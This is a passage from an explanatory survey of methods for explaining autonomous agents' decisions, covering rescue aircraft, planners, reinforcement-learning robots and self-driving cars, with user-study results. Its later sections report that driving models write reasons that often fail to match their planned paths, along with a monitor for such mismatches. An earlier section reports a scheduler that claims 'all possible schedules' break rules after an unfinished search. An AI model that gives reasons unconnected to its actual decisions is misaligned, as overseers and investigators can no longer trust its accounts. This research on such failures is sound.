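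The evidence that contrastive explanations improved understanding is weak. Participants rated their own understanding, and the contrastive group gave higher ratings in only one of the six scenarios, the one with the missing mixer. With six separate tests and a *p*-value of 0.04, that difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups did not differ in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail. When participants later saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and neither clearly in the remaining two.

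One scenario where they preferred the full version was the flight to the charging station. The contrastive explanation was that the aircraft flew towards the station instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. But the obvious question was why it had left the rescuer, and only the full explanation mentioned the low battery. Winikoff suspects a similar mismatch in a pancake scenario, where the foil was tossing the pancake instead of using a spatula. He recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

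The full explanations may also have lost some trust for a reason unrelated to length. In the two supply-delivery scenarios, the explanations mentioned a task to guide the rescuer, which the aircraft had not agreed to do.

Both machines behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the extra trust was deserved, but the study can't show whether contrastive answers help people notice bad decisions. Winikoff cites a more relevant result by Omeiza and colleagues (2021) on self-driving cars. People given contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people given ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

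### Forcing the alternative into the planner

A BDI agent chooses among plans that programmers have written. An automated planner builds a new plan each time from a description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the goal and a measure of cost. There is no ready-made branch for the foil, so Krarup and colleagues make the planner construct one:

1. The user chooses a question, such as "Why is action A not used in the plan?"
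2. The software turns the user's alternative into a constraint, here that the plan must include A, and adds it to the planning problem.
3. The same planner solves the new problem.
4. A separate program checks that the result is also valid in the original problem.
5. The user compares the two plans and their costs, and can then add further constraints.

In their warehouse example, a robot named Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, long before a second robot, Jerry, arrives with the pallet. The user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. In the new plan, Tom prepares the shelf at minute 17 and gets in Jerry's way, and the job takes 27.5 minutes instead of 20. The user learns how much longer the job would take with the delay, and why.

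Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 840 randomly generated questions. The median extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem, although one question added almost two minutes. The planner found no answer to 86 of the questions within the time limit.

On many of the harder problems, the forced alternative turned out better than the original plan. Planners often cannot search every possibility, and the constraint led this one to a plan it had missed. In those cases the true answer to "why not Q?" was that there was no good reason, which an investigator would want to know. It is harder to detect the opposite mistake, where the planner finds only a poor way of doing Q and the original plan looks better than it was.

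### Correcting the user's map

A plan can also look wrong because the person has the wrong information. Model reconciliation is a method for finding the correction she needs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the person's model of the robot and its situation that makes the robot's best plan also the best plan in her model. In an example from *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), the whole explanation is one missing fact, that the robot must tuck in its hand before it moves to another place.

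Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, tried the method in a mock search and rescue. A robot is inside a damaged building, and a person outside directs it using a map from before the disaster. Rubble may have changed twenty passages, but if the robot takes a long detour, the person needs to hear only about the one or two that would otherwise offer a shorter route. The researchers call this a minimally complete explanation, meaning the smallest set of corrections to the person's map that makes the robot's plan the best one on that map.

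The researchers first asked students to play the robot and correct a teammate's map. Students mostly listed every difference, but when asked to use as little information as possible, most produced minimally complete explanations. In a second study, 27 participants directed the robot and judged whether its routes were the best available. They earned points for correct judgements and lost a few for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations were usually right.

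The robot could instead avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the person expects. In these problems, the routes that looked best on the old map had a plan cost of 16 units, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes. Explaining the robot's own routes took an average of 2.5 corrections.

In these experiments the robot's map was always the accurate one. If a faulty sensor had reported rubble in an open corridor, the same method would have changed the person's map to match until the needless detour looked best, and she would have approved it with more confidence than before. Krarup and colleagues allow that either the user or the planner may be mistaken, and their user may decide that the planner's model is wrong and keep her own plan.

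### Explanations that cite rules

None of these answers covers whether the robot was allowed to do what it did. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, work with agents whose programmers have written down permissions and obligations. In their example, a self-driving car is normally permitted to drive through a junction on a green light and is obliged to stop if pedestrians are crossing. "Normally" means that the rule allows exceptions. The agent can break rules, but each breach adds a penalty, and the agent looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty.

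They built a program that schedules nurses. It gives a schedule five penalty points for each understaffed shift, plus one for each missing nurse, and three for each preference it ignores. If a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has 3 February off, the program forbids that day off, makes a new schedule and lists the rules the new schedule breaks. The explanation is that every schedule without that day off would break the rule that Zelda's first weekly day off must be a Saturday.

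A rescue aircraft could give the same kind of answer. Suppose one rule requires it to stay with any rescuer it is guiding, another forbids it to continue a task on a low battery, and breaking the battery rule carries the larger penalty. When the operator asks why it left a rescuer, it can cite the battery rule. It should also report that it broke the other rule, because the person who set the penalties decided in advance that a rescuer could be left without a guide.

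The second nurse example shows how such an answer can go wrong. A user asks why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February. The program searches for a schedule that gives him the shift, but after five seconds without a new result it stops and uses the latest one it has found. That schedule puts another nurse, Yanni, on a night shift she did not want. The user then reads that "all possible schedules" would violate policies, which the unfinished search has not established. The program adds a note that other schedules may break different rules, but the note leaves out the possibility that one might break none.

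Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said the one about Howard made sense, and the other three said it did after a second reading. Five wanted more information. Nobody could have told from the wording that the central claim was unproven, and a manager who repeated it to Howard would be giving him a reason she couldn't verify.

### Checking the reasons afterwards

These answers help with accountability because they consist of separate claims that an investigator can check. If the aircraft left the rescuer because of a belief that its battery was low, a log of the battery's voltage can show whether the belief was true. If it was false, the investigator can next question the people who made or maintained the sensor. If it was true, the investigator can ask who ranked charging above guiding, and whether the commander knew about that ranking when she approved the flight.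 These checks identify the people who should account for each part of the decision, though they don't prove that anyone deserves blame.

An answer that includes the rule behind a choice can also be what Miller calls a justification, a reason to think the decision was good, though the rule itself may be bad.

These methods only work if the system actually runs on explicit goals, plans or rules. Robots trained by reinforcement learning usually have no plan tree to read. Researchers can watch such a robot and ascribe beliefs and intentions to it, which Winikoff mentions as a possible extension, but the explanation then describes their model of the robot and may not match what produced its behaviour. Even a BDI aircraft may rely on a neural network to decide from camera images that nobody is lying under the rubble. The operator can learn from the plan tree that the aircraft moved on because it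 held this belief, but not why it held the belief.

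## A rescue team of robots trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike the BDI aircraft, a rescue robot might learn by practice how to search a collapsed office block. If it reaches a smoky corridor with a victim somewhere beyond, it could drive through the smoke, take a longer route by the stairs, or wait for a second robot. If it drives into the smoke, we can't search a plan tree for the reason, because it has none.

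### How a robot learns a policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A robot's state is the information it has about its situation, such as its camera image and battery level. At each step, the robot takes an action, ends up in a new state and receives a reward, a number its designers have attached to the outcome. They might give it 10 points for reaching a victim and take away one for each minute. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. The value of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy.

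A common method, Q-learning, corrects these values after every step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the robot's estimate for entering the corridor is 4. It enters, loses one point to smoke damage, and its best next action has an estimated value of 6. If γ is 0.9, the value based on this experience alone is −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, from 4 to 4.04.

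Training can repeat such corrections millions of times. There are usually too many states to list, so a neural network stores the results in its weights. No correction records a reason such as "smoke is acceptable when a victim is near". The reward doesn't supply a reason either, because it reflects what the designers wanted to encourage, and the robot may have learned a different habit that earned just as many points in training.

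Researchers therefore have to reconstruct the reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or a whole policy. An investigator usually has to explain the sequence of actions in a mission that went wrong, but the survey lists only 13 works on sequences and more than 170 on policies.

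### Explaining one action

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the robot's camera image. It can be made by blurring one small region at a time and recording how much the network's output changes. The regions that matter most to the output appear brightest. If the brightest patch in the corridor covers a gap in the rubble, the operator will naturally conclude that the robot is heading for it.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested conclusions of this kind on programs that play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and can reach the top layers by opening a tunnel. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the bright patch did not reliably follow. In another game, Amidar, the displayed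 score was often bright. Altering the score in four ways made the program play worse by different amounts but hardly changed the maps. The researchers also found no substantial link between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although closer enemies had seemed brighter.

Atrey and colleagues also found 46 claims in published papers that relied on saliency maps, and only three of those claims had any further experimental support. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test. The rescue robot's designers could test their own hypotheses by moving the gap in a simulator.

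Reward decomposition shows what the robot is trading off. It splits the value of each action into the parts that make up the reward. These are invented values for the choice at the corridor:

| Action | Reaching the victim | Damage to the robot | Time | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the smoke | 8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Take the stairs | 6.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| Wait for the second robot | 5.0 | −0.2 | −4.0 | 0.8 |

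The smoke route loses 2.5 more points for damage than the stairs, but gains 1.5 for the better chance of reaching the victim and 1.5 for the time saved. If the designers had doubled the penalty for damage, the smoke route would have scored 1.0 and the stairs 3.0. An investigator can therefore ask whoever set the penalty to justify it.

The figures are still only the robot's predictions. If fires never spread during its training, −3.0 may be far too optimistic, yet the table will look just as precise. The table also omits anything the designers left out of the reward, such as the danger to a firefighter in the same smoke.

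A counterfactual state is a situation as close as possible to the real one in which the robot would have acted differently. For the corridor, it might be the same camera image with slightly thicker smoke, in which the robot takes the stairs. The operator learns that the robot responds to smoke, and roughly how much smoke makes it take the stairs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactuals help people assign blame, but that researchers have so far used them in reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

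Several small changes may each reverse a decision. If either thickening the smoke or removing a chair from the image would have sent the robot to the stairs, an operator who sees only the smoke example will think the robot more sensible than it is.

### Explaining a whole policy

A commander who is deciding whether to send the robot can use a policy summary, which is a selection of examples of its behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, a program that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, uses the robot's own estimates of each action's value to find the moments when the robot's choice matters most, and includes a few steps before and after each one. The commander could see how the robot handles smoky corridors and broken stairs without watching it cross empty rooms for hours.

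But if the robot has never learned that a sagging floor is dangerous, it will give all its actions there similar values. HIGHLIGHTS will then treat the moment as unimportant and leave it out of the summary. The summary shows the commander how the robot handles the dangers it has learned about but doesn't warn her about the others.

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the policy. Saulières found that decision trees were the most common kind, with 17 works. Software records what the robot does in many states and fits a tree to the records. The tree might read: "If the smoke is thick and no victim is within ten metres, take the stairs; otherwise go through." The commander can read that in seconds, but it describes the imitation rather than the policy itself. A tree that matches the robot in 95% of states could be wrong about nearly every burning corridor if those make up only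 a few per cent of the records. She should ask how well the tree matches the robot in the dangerous states alone.

Engineers can avoid the problem by making the policy interpretable by design. Silva and colleagues did this with decision trees that performed well compared with a neural network, according to Saulières. Other methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory, to divide the credit for a policy's output among its inputs.

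### Recognising a robot's goal

Even a faithful explanation fails if people misread it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four programs to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding each for a different goal: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing its lives as fast as possible. A hundred people looked at explanations of the programs' choices and picked the goal from the four. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

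| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants found the sentence about the next action almost as clear as the video, but they did little better with it than by guessing. With saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about these maps, but only 24% of those 188 were right.

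Participants answered just four questions per method, and some found the instructions confusing, so clearer instructions might raise the scores. But the results cast doubt on studies that measure understanding by asking people whether they understood. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants gave average ratings of 4.50 and 4.63 to the statement that two kinds of causal diagram had helped them understand what the agents were doing.

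### Summaries and answers for a team of robots

A team adds the difficulty that nobody may have a complete record of the mission. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study simulated robots that each follow their own policy, see only nearby squares of a grid and share no clock. In one of their settings, the robots rescue victims and fight fires. The researchers summarise a mission as a Hasse diagram, a chart of which tasks came before which:

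1. The software lists the tasks that each robot completed, in order.
2. It draws one node for each task and labels it with every robot that took part.
3. It draws an arrow from each robot's task to that robot's next task.
4. It removes any arrow that only repeats a longer path.

Suppose robot 1 clears an obstacle, robot 2 checks the stairs, and the two then rescue a victim together. Robot 3 fights a fire. The diagram labels the rescue with robots 1 and 2 and has arrows to it from the obstacle and the stairs. No arrow connects the fire to the rescue, because no robot's record shows which came first.

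With nine robots and seven tasks, the new method's diagram had eight nodes, while an older method that draws a separate graph for each robot needed 534 in all. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since each diagram covers one mission and the older graphs covered a hundred. Those hundred missions also produced a hundred different diagrams, so no plan was more frequent than any other. The display that Boggess and colleagues tested shows only the three most frequent plans, and a commander who saw three of these hundred would know little about what the robots might do next time.

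The software also answers questions about behaviour across many simulated missions. For "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?", it finds the missions in which they did C and notes which tasks came earlier and which had no known order. It then searches for the shortest set of conditions that separates these cases from the rest. The answer might be that task A *must* be complete and task B *may* need to be. For "Why don't they do C when only A is complete?", it compares the situation in the question with the cases in which they did C and reports what is missing. For "What do they do after C?", it lists the tasks that came next and, separately, those that may have.

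The word "must" in the software's explanations is stronger than the evidence, which only shows what the robots did in simulations. If the robots always cleared an obstacle before a rescue, even though the rescue didn't require it, the software would report that they had to, and a commander might delay a rescue to have the obstacle removed unnecessarily. The word "may" can be too weak to be useful. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

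Twenty people used the team summaries to answer questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and what order the tasks had to happen in. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6, compared with 3.1 when they used the separate graphs. In a second study, 21 people read answers to the three kinds of question and predicted what the robots would do. Their predictions were significantly better for all three kinds than with the older method, and the differences were large.

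However, the older method could not express uncertainty. One question asked participants to select every task that *could* come next, and only the new answers listed the possible tasks along with the certain ones. The study shows that people can understand and use statements about what may happen next, but part of the improvement came from information that the other explanations lacked. Neither study included people who received no explanation.

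### Telling safe robots from unsafe ones

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people understand a robot that is about to fail. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything while an attacker forced harmful actions on it. The unsafe version had no defence, while each safe version had one of three patches, such as a separate safety policy that takes over when the estimated risk is high.

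A local explanation gave two numbers for a particular moment: the reward the robot could expect from its task and its risk of breaking a safety rule. A global explanation was a graph that grouped similar situations, described each group in English and showed which actions led from one group to another. The combined explanation, xSRL, added the numbers to the graph.

The researchers recruited 270 people, 30 for each pairing of an explanation with a patch. Participants watched videos of the robot, including one in which it failed under attack and one in which a patched version succeeded. They answered three questions about each version: what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also said which version was safer.

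| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe robot | Correct answers, safe robots | Chose the safer robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% | 63 of 90 people |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% | 76 of 90 people |
| Combined | 60.4% | 77.4% | 73 of 90 people |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that combined explanations work better than either kind alone, but for the unsafe robot they worked no better than the graph alone. For the safe robots, combined explanations led to ten more correct answers out of 270 than the graph did, and the researchers report no significance test. The paper's figure of 40.2% for people who saw the graph of a robot with one of the patches also appears to be an error, because the overall average of 73.7% is possible only if that figure was about 68%.

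Even with the best explanations, people got about 107 of 270 questions about the unsafe robot wrong. The averages merge the three questions, so some of those people may have known that the robot would crash and misjudged only why it turned. That would matter much less to an operator than failing to predict the crash. But 17 of the 90 people given combined explanations chose the unprotected robot as the safer one, although they had seen a video of it failing. Participants understood the robot least when it was unsafe, which is when an operator most needs to understand it.

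The explanations may have caused some of the mistakes. The graph correctly predicted 63.4% of the unprotected robot's actions in normal operation and 42.8% under attack. It predicted only about a third of the patched robots' actions, yet people answered questions about those robots best. They probably relied more on the graph's general shape, or on the videos, than on the graph's details. The paper claims an error of less than 33.5% in its risk estimates, but its results range from 33.2% to 62.8%, and only one of the five robots is below 33.5%.

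Developers may benefit more than operators. Shefin and colleagues used the risk estimates to find the robot's most dangerous states, attacked it in those states and tested which patch protected it best. Developers can use such tests to fix the robot before anyone depends on it. According to *BXRL* (2026), it is still an open question whether explanations of recurring behaviour help the people who supervise a finished system understand it and make better decisions in safety-critical work.

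### Changing what the robot does

An operator usually can't retrain a robot, but she may be able to change its surroundings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) try to show her what to change. A world model is a network that predicts the state that will follow a given action by the robot. They added a reverse world model, which takes a state and the action that led to it and infers the previous state.

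Suppose the rescue robot stops at a corridor that the operator wants it to enter. The forward model predicts the scene after it enters, and the reverse model uses that prediction to infer the scene that would normally have come before. If the inferred scene shows the same corridor without the fire hose lying across the floor, the operator can guess that the hose is the problem and have someone move it.

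Singh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot that makes coffee by a strange recipe, with ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Seventy people watched the robot go wrong and chose the cause from 16 combinations of an object and a verb. Those who also saw the generated pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others. They took about as long as the others, reported less mental effort and trusted the robot more. They did worst when the missing object was not essential to the recipe, perhaps because they saw no reason why its absence would matter. Only 27% of them found that cause, compared with 3% of those who did not see the pictures.

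The researchers deliberately trained each robot in a single unchanging room, so that any alteration would confuse it. The generated pictures therefore showed more or less the original room, and participants could find the cause by comparing two images. A robot trained in thousands of different buildings would have no single scene to compare with the real one, and its pictures might be much harder to interpret. The method as described doesn't run the policy on the generated scene to check that the robot would do what the user wanted, although that test would be easy to add.

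Singh and colleagues did not ask participants to change the room and try again, so we do not know whether better diagnosis would have let them steer the robot. In a burning building, the operator may know that the hose is the problem but have nobody who can reach it.

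## A self-driving car explained by simulating alternatives

A self-driving car is driving straight when another vehicle cuts in front and slows down. The car moves into the left lane, and its passenger asks why. She could guess that the slow vehicle was the cause, as the people in Singh and colleagues' experiment guessed what had confused their robot. To test the guess, someone would have to rerun the scene with the other vehicle driving differently. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a program called CEMA that does this a hundred times and looks for patterns in the results.

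### How CEMA finds a reason

CEMA needs a record of the scene and a simulator that can play it forward in different ways. Gyevnar and colleagues used IGP2, a planner that predicts where nearby vehicles are heading and then tries out sequences of manoeuvres for its own car. To explain the lane change, CEMA does the following:

1. It takes the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It picks a possible future for each of the other vehicles at random, guided by IGP2's predictions. The vehicle ahead might slow down and turn right, or it might drive on.
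3. It runs the car's planner in this version of the scene and records whether the car changes lanes, how long it takes to reach its destination, how smoothly it drives and whether it hits anything.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has 100 versions.
5. It measures which events go with the lane change, and how the results with a lane change differ from those without.
6. It puts the strongest reasons into a sentence.

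Here are some invented counts for 100 runs:

| What another vehicle did | Runs | Runs in which the car changed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slowed down | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| Vehicle ahead did not slow down | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Vehicle behind sped up | 50 | 26 (52%) |
| Vehicle behind did not speed up | 50 | 26 (52%) |

The car changes lanes eight times as often when the vehicle ahead slows down, and the vehicle behind makes no difference, so CEMA would mention only the vehicle ahead. In practice, CEMA fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that uses all the events together to predict whether the car will change lanes, and ranks the events by their weight in the model.

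CEMA finds the car's aim by comparing the simulated runs with and without the lane change. Suppose the car takes an average of 40 seconds to reach its destination in the 52 runs with a lane change and 47 seconds in the other 48, and no run ends in a collision. Because the lane change saves seven seconds on average, CEMA's explanation would be that the car changed lanes to get there sooner. If the passenger asks why that was quicker, the explanation can include the slow vehicle.

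The method follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives close to what really happened and choose as the cause whatever most reliably goes with the outcome. The method also saves engineers from writing a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each factor depends on the others, which would be hard to keep up to date in moving traffic.

In records of real traffic, such a correlation would be weak evidence of a cause, because a third factor could have caused both events. In the simulator, the other vehicles' movements are random, so they probably do explain the difference. Relative speed is an exception, because a car that changes lanes can keep its speed, while one that stays behind a slow vehicle has to match it. CEMA's answer that the other vehicle "is slower than us" may therefore describe something that is partly a result of the lane change.

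### Testing CEMA's explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues tried CEMA on four traffic scenes that experts had already explained, and it found the same causes. In one test with 20 vehicles on a wider road, CEMA still picked out the important features from 180, most of which were irrelevant. Its ranking changed little when they used far fewer simulations or made the predictions about other vehicles much vaguer.

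Fifty-four people watched animations of the scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words, so that their explanations could be compared with CEMA's. Another 200 people then rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scene, they saw ten explanations drawn at random from five by CEMA and the 25 best-rated human ones. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3, and the human ones averaged 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Among raters who did not know which explanations came from CEMA, the difference was 0.22 and statistically significant.

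This is a fair result for a program, but the human writers were not experts and could only guess the car's reasons from a video. The study also did not test whether an explanation helped anyone predict the car's behaviour or notice a mistake.

Trust rose slightly after people read the explanations but stayed low. Several participants suggested they would have preferred the car to drive more cautiously. In one scene, the car enters a junction without stopping, and CEMA explains that stopping would have taken longer. A passenger may understand this explanation and trust the car less as a result. She has learned that someone designed the car to save time there, and she can ask the company to defend that choice.

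### Letting a language model question the simulator

CEMA can't interpret a passenger's question by itself, so the researchers coded each question by hand. A language model could read the question and write a fluent answer, but it might invent the reason. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, tried to prevent this with a method called AXIS, in which the language model runs experiments before it answers. It has four commands:

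- *What* reports what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.
- *Whatif* makes a vehicle do something different from a given moment on.
- *Remove* takes a vehicle out of the scene.
- *Add* puts a new one in.

In a lane-change example, the language model first queries vehicle 1's behavior, which shows that it was merging into the self-driving car's lane. The model then simulates the car staying in its lane, which is less safe and less efficient. When the model removes vehicle 1, the car no longer changes lanes. A check of vehicle 2 shows that it was giving way, so the model rules it out as an influence. After at most ten rounds, the model generates a final explanation that identifies vehicle 1's merge as the cause.

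Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 explained the same kind of manoeuvre differently, writing that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space" for the car to change lanes. In this scene vehicle 1 was in the way, but the answer sounds reasonable because drivers often change lanes when a space opens. A model that only narrates can fall back on what drivers usually do. With AXIS, the simulator can test the claim that vehicle 1 caused the lane change by removing vehicle 1 and checking that the car stays in its lane. An investigator can repeat that run without the language model.

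The language model can still draw conclusions that its experiments did not test. In the example, it based its conclusion about vehicle 2 on what that vehicle was doing, and the example includes no run with vehicle 2 removed.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenes with five language models and no human participants. Another language model, Claude 3.5, graded each explanation by comparing it with one written by the researchers. Claude also used each explanation to predict the car's destination and next action. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the language model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS.

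| Language model | Correctness (out of 5) | Destination predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness improved for all five models, but the standard errors were about 0.3 points, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The comparison also favours AXIS, because the researchers used its best-scoring explanation from any round for each question, while the model alone had one attempt. A passenger would get the last explanation, which may not be the best. With no explanation, Claude predicted 56% of destinations and 53% of actions, so the explanations that models wrote without AXIS were often little help.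 For predicting the next action, three models' AXIS explanations were also no better than no explanation.

AXIS did worst in scenes where a vehicle behaved irrationally or was hidden from view. The language models seemed to operate as if everyone obeys the rules of the road. They never simulated another driver breaking those rules, which accident investigators would often need to do.

### From causes to justifications

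Correctly identifying what caused a decision doesn't by itself justify it, since the decision may still have been bad. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review of research on explaining self-driving cars, that what counts as a good decision depends partly on the designers' ethical standards.

In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a short outline of her doctoral research, Montese (2026) tries to get closer to a justification by finding a car's priorities. In her example, a car about to change lanes brakes hard when another vehicle pushes in. It could have slowed gently, or driven on expecting the other driver to yield. She aims to produce the explanation that the car had two goals, changing lanes and staying safe, and put safety first when it couldn't achieve both. A critic could accept that priority and still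 argue that gentler braking would have been safe enough.

Montese's method uses recordings to build a graph of the situations a car meets, how often it takes each action and what follows. The car's "intention" to let a pedestrian cross, for example, is the probability that it will do so from its current situation. If this is low, the car may have other priorities, or it may be unable to stop. To distinguish between these explanations, Montese is working on a second figure, which is the highest probability the car could achieve if it chose every action to let the pedestrian cross. If the actual probability is 30% and the maximum is 35%, the car could hardly have done better. If the maximum is 95%, an investigator would want to know what the car was doing instead. As with any intention ascribed from outside, neither figure necessarily matches what produced the car's behaviour.

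*CARE Drive A Framework for Evaluating Reason-Responsiveness of Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers give a model the same driving scene with and without human reasons, such as safety or fairness, and see whether its decision changes.

### Driving models that write their own reasons

Some newer driving models produce a reason along with each decision. A vision-language-action model plans a car's path from camera images, often after generating text such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes interpretability as one of the clear advantages of these models, but lists matching the reasoning to the car's control as an unsolved problem. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims that producing the action and the reason together "eliminates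 potential mismatches".

Tests from 2026 contradict that claim. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the text that four models had written and measured how far the planned path moved. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example, should move the path to the other side. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked how often the path went in the direction that the unedited text gave. These are the results for the three models they tested on the same set of real driving events:

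| Model | Largest effect of changing the meaning, compared with blanking the cameras | Path went in the stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text usually describes the path correctly but has little effect on it. Deleting the text moved the path more than reversing its meaning did. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so the text and the path may agree only because both follow the instruction. NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models respond more to the text's meaning, but their stated direction predicts the path no better than chance. Telling the fourth model, ORION, to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase.

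The Alpamayo figures may exaggerate the problem, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on. A car that nudges left on a road curving right can still end up on the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided this by comparing Alpamayo-1.5's paths with the lanes on a map. They examined 150 of its outputs by hand and judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, usually because the text described something that wasn't there. For lane changes, only 16 of 42 reasons were reliable. In 26 of the 100 outputs with reliable reasons, the path failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre.

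Those mismatches could serve as a warning, since seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built a monitor to detect mismatches while the car drives, and it caught most of the unsafe ones but also gave many false alarms. They picked scenes to cover as many situations as possible, so the rates don't show how often Alpamayo-1.5 goes wrong in ordinary traffic.

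Researchers disagree about how much Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning influences its actions. Yu and colleagues cite a simulator study, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shapes its actions but ORION's does not. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions and its path did not change, but they tried this on only one scene. Manalu and colleagues found a modest effect.

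Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions about causes in traffic, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing. Models that answered well were no better than the others at planning a path, so neither skill is good evidence of the other.

The mismatches have at least two likely sources. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some models produce the text and the path separately from the same visual information, so a model can write that the car will yield to a pedestrian but plan a path that doesn't yield. Training data can add to the problem. For *XCoT-VLA* (2026), researchers had other models infer the reasons behind recorded drives from the scene and the path. A model trained this way learns to write plausible reasons for what a driver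 did, whether or not those were the driver's reasons. Developers are trying to reduce these mismatches. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-R1 was trained partly with a method that rewards consistency between reasoning and action.

An investigator who reads that the car was slowing for a pedestrian knows what the model wrote, but not whether the text or the pedestrian affected the car's path. To find out, she would need to edit the text or remove the pedestrian from the images and see whether the path changes.

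### Explanations for each stage of driving

Many self-driving cars divide the work into stages, and CEMA explains only the planning. Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on explaining the different stages, which they had found in a search in September 2023. They did not match explanations to users in detail, but the kinds of explanation they found suggest who could use them:

| Stage | Typical explanations | Likely users |
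|---|---|---|
| Perception: detecting vehicles, people and signs | Heat maps; networks that identify recognisable features, such as the shape of a sign | Engineers looking for detection errors |
| Prediction: estimating what others will do | Decision trees; scores for how much each feature counted | Engineers, and investigators with expert help |
| Planning: choosing a manoeuvre and path | Sentences about aims and causes; search trees that experts can read | Passengers and investigators |
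| Control: steering, accelerating and braking | Very few methods | Specialists in control |
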